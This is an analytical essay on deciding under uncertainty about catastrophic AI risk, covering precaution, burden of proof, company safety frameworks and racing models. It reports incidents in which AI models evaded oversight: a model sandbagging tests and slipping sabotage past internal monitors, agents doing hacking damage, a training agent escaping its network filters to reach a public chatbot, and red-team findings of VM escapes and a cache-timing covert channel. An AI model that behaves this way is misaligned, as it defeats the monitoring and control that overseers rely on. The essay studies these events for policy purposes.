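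Delayed cures are the clearest example of the harm that caution can do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an official might compare the two dangers. An official following maximin would not make this comparison and would choose the delay whenever it ruled out extinction, however many people died of diseases that AI could have cured.

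It also gives no answer if both options could end in extinction. Without advanced AI, for example, people might fail to contain an engineered pandemic that AI could have helped them stop. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible could exclude one of these scenarios. But judging which threats are credible requires at least a rough estimate of their probabilities, and people who disagree about AI disagree mostly about those probabilities.

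The rule's past uses are another reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. He also points out that a society facing many dangers with unknown odds could spend everything on the first one and have nothing left for a serious harm with a 90% chance of occurring.

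He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His argument is much stronger for precautions that sacrifice little than for a ban on AI. A company gives up little by monitoring its internal agents, so the condition about small losses holds, but a permanent ban might mean giving up cures for cancer.

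### Waiting to learn

A decision maker can sometimes wait for better evidence instead of going ahead or giving up. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value," and it is greatest when one of the choices can't be undone.

Suppose a company's new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and would bring $10 trillion of benefits if it is safe and $100 trillion of losses if it is dangerous. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or $4.5 trillion. If waiting a year would cost $1 trillion and was certain to reveal whether the system is dangerous, the company could wait and deploy it only if it was safe. The expected value would then be 0.95 × 10 − 1, or $8.5 trillion.

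The value of waiting depends largely on how likely research during the year is to expose a dangerous system. If the chance is only 10%, waiting is worth $4 trillion, less than deploying at once. In this example, the chance has to be above 20% for waiting to be worth more. A pause without useful safety research would delay the benefits of deployment without reducing the risk.

Jones's model of the gamble has no such option, although he says that it may be best to delay AI until people can lower the risk. Tom Houlden added a pause for safety work in a post also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*. After he corrected an error in his code, pausing was the best choice in his model under some assumptions.

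People use the same reasoning to argue for delaying regulation. Until 2023, official guidance suggested that American regulators consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but it warned that delay has costs too. As Sunstein observes, those costs are hard to calculate without the information that regulators would be waiting for.

Waiting to regulate is a government's best choice only if a warning is likely to come before the catastrophe, people recognise it, and it leaves them enough time to respond. Even if each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 34%.

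Events in the summer of 2026 partly support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning that led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but the company had missed earlier signs. A more capable system might give no warning, or leave too little time to respond to one.

It therefore helps to ask how easily people could reverse each step. A government can repeal a rule that makes companies report incidents, and a company can restart a paused training run. A company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once other people have downloaded them. An agency that hands a service to AI agents and then dismisses the staff who understood it could go back only slowly and at great expense.

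Caution also has irreversible effects. People die while a cure is delayed, and a temporary rule can create an agency or an industry with an interest in keeping it. Still, most of these mistakes leave a society that can correct them, while extinction leaves no one to do so. That is a good reason to accept some delay before irreversible steps, as long as someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision.

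### Who has to prove what

When evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. A drug company generally has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while a software company can usually release a program without showing that it is safe. AI companies started under the rule for software, and many people who fear catastrophe would prefer a rule closer to the one for medicines.

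The essay in Homeland Security Newswire places the burden of proof on those who warn of a danger. It criticizes, among others, Dario Amodei's statement in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The essay accepts that this claim deserves serious investigation, but calls it extraordinary and says it needs extraordinary evidence. It cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model of the discipline required.

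In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could become hot enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a project leader, thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. His view is close to maximin reasoning. Hans Bethe, who checked the idea, never believed it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he found unjustified assumptions in the calculations of Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm.

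This example supports the opposite burden of proof from the one the essay recommends. The people who wanted to set off the bomb had to satisfy themselves that it wouldn't burn the atmosphere, and the others took precautions without first requiring Teller to prove that it would.

It is less clear how thoroughly they did so before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, wrote that physicists did the calculations only after the test, which conflicts with Bethe's account of checking the idea early in the project. Matheny also wrote that, by one account, Enrico Fermi had put the chance of disaster as high as 10%. The best-known report, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, dates from 1946. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the conclusions before Trinity had required longer extrapolations from known facts.

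People in the AI debate often simplify the story further. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* responds to an OpenAI researcher who wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought their test might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran it anyway. The physicists were mainly worried about nitrogen, and they had strong arguments that it wouldn't burn.

The 1946 report compares how fast very hot air would gain energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it would lose energy through radiation from its hot electrons. The reaction can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss. The physicists didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than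 the ones they were planning could have produced such temperatures.

Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support. They were right to be cautious. In 1954, the American designers of a hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. It did, and the explosion was almost three times as powerful as they had expected.

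AI researchers can't do the same calculation, because they have no equivalent of the two rates. Physicists knew what ignition required and could put an upper limit on the quantities they hadn't measured. Nobody knows which combination of abilities would let an AI system escape control permanently, or how to put an upper limit on how likely it is to try. Unlike nitrogen, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The outcome also depends on how people respond.

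PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT that would require companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system before releasing it. The result would be no more reliable than its inputs, so it couldn't provide the reassurance that the nitrogen calculation did. But companies would have to write down their assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge.

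Requiring developers to prove complete safety would amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to prove that about a highly capable agent. Waiting for critics to prove that a catastrophe will happen might mean waiting until it is under way. A more workable rule would demand stronger evidence of safety for steps that could do more damage and would be harder to reverse. An AI company would need little evidence to release a slightly better chatbot, but a great deal to let agents run its research with few human checks. Whatever the standard, the companies should have to supply the evidence, because they hold the transcripts, training records and unreleased models.

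## How AI companies turn evidence into decisions

AI companies usually have to act on the evidence about their own models before anyone else sees it. Since 2023 the leading ones have published safety frameworks that say which test results trigger which safeguards. Writing the rules in advance makes sense because a company that has just finished an expensive model has strong reasons to read an unclear result as reassuring.

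### From a named harm to a decision

A framework starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. The company works out what abilities a model would need to cause that harm or make it much easier, and these become the capability threshold. Testers then measure how close a new model comes to the threshold. If it is far below, the company goes ahead with its usual safeguards. Otherwise it adds stronger ones, limits who can use the model, or stops work until the safeguards are ready.

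According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies typically include conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. Such testing is hard to do well. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework and found that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, which can make a model look safer than it is (Anthropic, 2026). The framework had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth between tests, but Anthropic couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its methods.

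Which harms a company chooses to track matters as much as how it tests for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well into separate "research categories". Requiring that a danger be measurable is reasonable, since nobody can compare a model with a threshold they can't measure. But much of what people fear about loss of control can't be measured, however severe it would be.

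### What the rules cover

The three leading American developers all have a threshold for automated AI research, but they define it differently. They differ even more on loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. OpenAI gives loss of control its own risk tier only in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, removing a pledge to halt development and adding regular Risk Reports on its deployed models.

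| Company | Threshold for automated AI research | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate take one year | Risk Reports assess misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. "Critical": AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | A risk tier in the governance framework; related abilities, such as hiding skills from testers, are research categories |
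| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tests of whether a model can reason about its situation, and evade oversight, well enough to undermine human control |

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not of researchers' productivity. That is harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could get twice as much done without progress doubling. A drawback of any threshold based on speed is that a company can confirm that it has been crossed only after the acceleration has begun.

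In September 2026 OpenAI added a broader promise. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This is a principle rather than a threshold, because it doesn't specify what evidence would show that self-improvement was safe.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

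Thresholds matter less than what a company does when it can't tell whether a model has crossed one. It can wait to apply stronger safeguards until tests show that the model is dangerous, or apply them as soon as tests fail to rule out danger.

Suppose two companies treat a model as dangerous if it could solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. Testers try 20 tasks and the model solves 8. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 22% to 61%, so the test neither shows that the model is dangerous nor rules it out. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the model with ordinary safeguards, while one that requires danger to be ruled out would add stronger ones. If the testers tried 200 tasks and the model solved 80, the interval would shrink to between 33% and 47%, and both companies would use ordinary safeguards.

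The choice also affects how thoroughly a company tests for danger. If it adds safeguards only after danger is proven, weak tests save it money because they rarely prove anything. If it must keep safeguards until it can rule danger out, it has a reason to improve its tests, since better ones might show that some expensive safeguards are unnecessary.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic chose the more cautious rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and allowed the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

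Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it had not found that it had. According to a Blockchain News summary of what Anthropic learned from its framework, models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Blockchain News adds that laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but companies have already released more powerful models by the time the trials finish.

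The decision was sound under most of the rules for acting on uncertain evidence. The safeguards were mainly stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. Wrongly leaving them out could have helped someone build a weapon. Adding them unnecessarily would have little effect on most customers, who never make such requests, and Anthropic could relax the filters if it found in later tests that the model didn't need them.

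It was also less strict in practice than it sounds, because earlier that month Anthropic had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were also missing, unnoticed, from the contractor chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February 2026 safety verdict after finding out. A company therefore has to check that a safeguard is running everywhere it should be, as well as decide to apply it.

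OpenAI followed the same rule for cyberattacks in August 2026, acting before it had a firm finding. Its "Critical" threshold covers models that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said early tests of GPT-6 Astra meant "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to a news article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready.

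Astra turned out to be over the most serious threshold, but OpenAI still released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, with what it described as significantly stronger protections. In these frameworks, a threshold usually determines how a company releases a model, and only sometimes whether it does.

### Whether the same rule works for loss of control

A biologist can list the steps involved in making a biological weapon and test whether a model helps with each. Nobody has an equivalent list for permanently escaping human control, so it's unclear what it would mean for a model to be "sufficiently far away" from doing so.

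Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. As with ASL-3, it took the extra step without finding that the model had crossed the threshold, though a report is a much smaller burden than a delay.

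Good behaviour in tests can't rule out loss of control either, because a capable model may recognise the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to check. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

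If a company can never rule out a danger, the cautious rule applies to every new model and no longer helps it decide which ones to stop. The rule can still justify precautions that are practical to take every time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the ASL-3 rule to a single run, and the rule works well here because restarting a run is easy.

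Larger decisions need a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases since the July incident and now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. Dario Amodei has proposed something similar for the whole industry. The Indian Express describes it as a series of checkpoints that a system would pass only with evidence of alignment that matched its capabilities.

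I think safety cases are the right approach for loss of control, because they make the company state its assumptions, and outsiders can look for the weakest one. But a safety case is limited by what researchers know. If they don't know how to test whether a model would resist control when it mattered, the safety case will have the same gap.

### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic's published estimates of the danger from its own models have risen in small steps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for future obligations, assessed whether models deployed that summer might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In another assessment, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier models, after seeing some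 willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These included the cases in Anthropic's own records and the attack on Hugging Face.

The incidents did not show that the models had a hidden plan. The February case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rested partly on the claim that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own and that their misalignment was limited to particular contexts. Anthropic's incidents are compatible with that claim, since the agents were pursuing a hacking task they had been given. But the agents still did real damage, so the claim was less reassuring than it sounded.

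How Anthropic found the incidents is also worrying. The office of Rep. Casar, another US congressman, pointed out in a letter that the earliest one happened in April, when the official rating was "very low", and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. That disclosure, not Anthropic's monitoring, led the company to the April incident. If OpenAI had not disclosed its failure, the August rating might have been the same as February's.

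The report covered other dangers too. A cybersecurity blogger's review, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the four ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". The other change concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and followed from the gap in the filters. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models now score near the maximum on its best tests of research tasks, so those tests can no longer measure how far a model is from the threshold.

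Anthropic relied more on estimates of how much AI speeds up its work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster with AI's help, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic remains below its own threshold because it judged the speedup to be less than twofold.

The higher rating had few immediate consequences. Anthropic decided not to release an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public models, but it did not slow development broadly. Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it but does not limit what the model might do inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by 2 September Anthropic had also disclosed temporarily halting some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents.

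Publishing the report was still useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was initially sceptical of such documents but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming details it could have kept to itself. Without these disclosures, few outsiders would know about the missing filters.

### What OpenAI paused, and when it resumed

According to its own statements, OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face with several pauses, which had different conditions for restarting. News reports often describe the response as a single two-week pause.

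| What OpenAI stopped | When | Condition for restarting | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Stronger isolation, checked for each kind of work | Some restarted fairly quickly; many were still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Better-secured research systems and wider monitoring | Training resumed |
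| The largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and proof that the safeguards work | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A confirmed fix and further attempts to break out | Training resumed, except for the model that had got out |

OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week pause. It described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so a full two weeks must have begun by about 4 August. Prothom Alo places the pause in August, but some of it could have fallen in July. The Indian Express reports that it lasted a little more than two weeks.

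There were two reasons for the pause, the attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable.

The September pause began after an agent in training reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for another way and found a gap in the network filters that let it reach the chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Because the company had written that assumption down, it could tell what had failed and which other runs depended on the same assumption.

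OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI reacted much more strongly than it had in early July, when it made repairs and resumed testing. Some reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the escape to 2 September. OpenAI's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives 20 September, which fits the 11 days the company counted before training resumed.

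Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research systems. They found unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines, and a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed many of these. It said in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had found no easy way to get online undetected by its monitors. That is a lower standard than finding no way online at all. It may be the best achievable, but it makes the safety of the restart depend heavily on the monitors.

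In a pilot review, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had recently found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

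The fate of the largest planned run is less clear. The Indian Express described it as still on hold in mid-September. OpenAI posted in October that frontier reinforcement learning had resumed, but the post did not mention that run. It may or may not be the run that METR began studying in November. OpenAI continued to hold back some finished models, and in November it named GPT-6.1 Astra as one of them.

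The July attack also exposed a gap in the framework. In it, OpenAI mainly promised not to deploy very capable models without adequate safeguards, but it never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework and covers training too.

OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the attack, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

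## How competition changes what leaders do with uncertain evidence

A company that decides for itself when to stop also has to consider what its rivals will do while it waits. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 leading figures in American AI agreed that AI might soon be progressing fast enough to require a slowdown, but that no company could realistically slow down alone. Greed only partly explains this, and three simple models show how leaders who all fear the same catastrophe can still bring it closer.

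### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to build a system that would do more harm than good. Each judges the evidence independently and has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten companies, that chance would be about 89%.

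Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain the general problem. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful project is worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Nobody in this model is selfish, and each agent's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent with the highest estimate decides what happens, and that estimate is usually too high. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

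Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents share their evidence. Each agent can also demand a better case before acting alone, because being the only one in favour is a sign of having made a mistake. Another option is to let the group decide. In the example with five companies, a majority vote would reduce the chance of going ahead from 67% to about 6%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

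The same arithmetic applies to a pause that needs everyone to take part. If each of five companies has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is only 33%.

One objection to deferring to the group is that this rule would also have stopped many good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that deferring to the group would have made history go better, but they reply that people may simply remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the concession.

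The 67% figure is probably too high for honest errors by AI companies, because their judgements aren't independent. Their researchers read the same papers and move between companies. If all five companies always made the same mistake, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 20%. On the other hand, people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it, so the founders of these companies are more optimistic than experts in general. They also expect to make money, which the model leaves out.

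### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that want to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

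A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

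s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams can afford to be more careful.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
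| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill matters little.

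This doesn't mean that AI companies should hide their progress from one another, because the teams in the model choose once and can't make agreements, while real companies can respond to each other for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, since seeing a rival close behind is a reason to cut corners when there is no agreement, but companies that have one need to see that the other is keeping its side. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the realistic complication that companies learn about a rival's internal models only after a delay.

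The 2013 model also assumes that any team can be safe if it goes slowly enough, but in practice somebody first has to work out how. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from it. A race can therefore leave even a cautious winner without the safety methods it needs.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

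A shared danger can make cooperation easier, but only if people know roughly where it begins. Suppose ten players can each pay up to €10 into a fund, and every player loses €15 unless the fund reaches a threshold. If they know that the threshold is €50 and nine of them have paid €5 each, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by paying €5. In this situation, which economists call a coordination game, everyone has a reason to pay if they expect the others to.

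Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from €0 to €100, with equal probability. Each extra euro reduces the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth only 15 cents to the player who pays it. Nobody pays, so everyone loses €15, although they could have prevented the loss for €10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had paid.

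A little uncertainty does not undermine cooperation. If the players know that the threshold is between €45 and €55, each euro contributed within that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who pays it. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range is wider than €15.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players received real money and decided how much to spend on preventing a loss to the whole group. When they knew the threshold for preventing the loss, they almost always cooperated, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour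 changed sharply around the point where theory predicts that cooperation will fail. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe nearly inevitable in such experiments, but people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all.

If this applies to AI, not knowing which capabilities would cause a catastrophe matters more than disagreement about how bad it would be. Nobody knows which capabilities would cause a permanent loss of control.

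But AI differs from these games in ways that could make cooperation harder or easier. Climate risk depends on total emissions, so one country's extra effort can make up for another's neglect, whereas nine careful AI companies can't make up for a tenth whose system escapes. A company that goes ahead may also earn enormous profits, while a player who refuses to pay keeps only a few euros. On the other hand, only a few companies are at the frontier, and *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that people cooperate more readily in coordination games when they can talk and watch what the others do. AI researchers can also try to find out where the danger begins, which players in the laboratory couldn't do. Better tests might therefore make an agreement easier to reach and each company's own decisions safer.

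### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic said its rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This was a promise to act alone, and Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026.

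Anthropic said in the new version that it faced a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

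Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to add very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to find that one had. They also point out that the promise was weaker than it sounded because, from the second version onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

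Williams and Freund, who work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's policy change because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act, which a written report is unlikely to do. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They became more positive after studying the new policy, because they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour.

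That is a good argument for honest wording, but it doesn't show that the promise was unworkable. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of an untested prediction about what rivals would do.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This closely resembles the leader's strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the second, every competitor near that level can already make such an argument, and Anthropic would delay until it was at least as safe as they were. Neither promise covers the most dangerous case in the race model, in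 which two companies are level with each other and one of them is careless.

OpenAI's training pauses later in the year suggest that a leading company can stop training for a short time even if its competitors don't. They don't show that a company could stop for a year and remain at the frontier.

Competition can also spread good practices. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the frameworks do exist. Adopting one also requires a company to give up much less than pausing would.

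### Asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The full text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

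*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed the statement. A copy of the list of signatories from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names, including 267 anonymous ones. It lists 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

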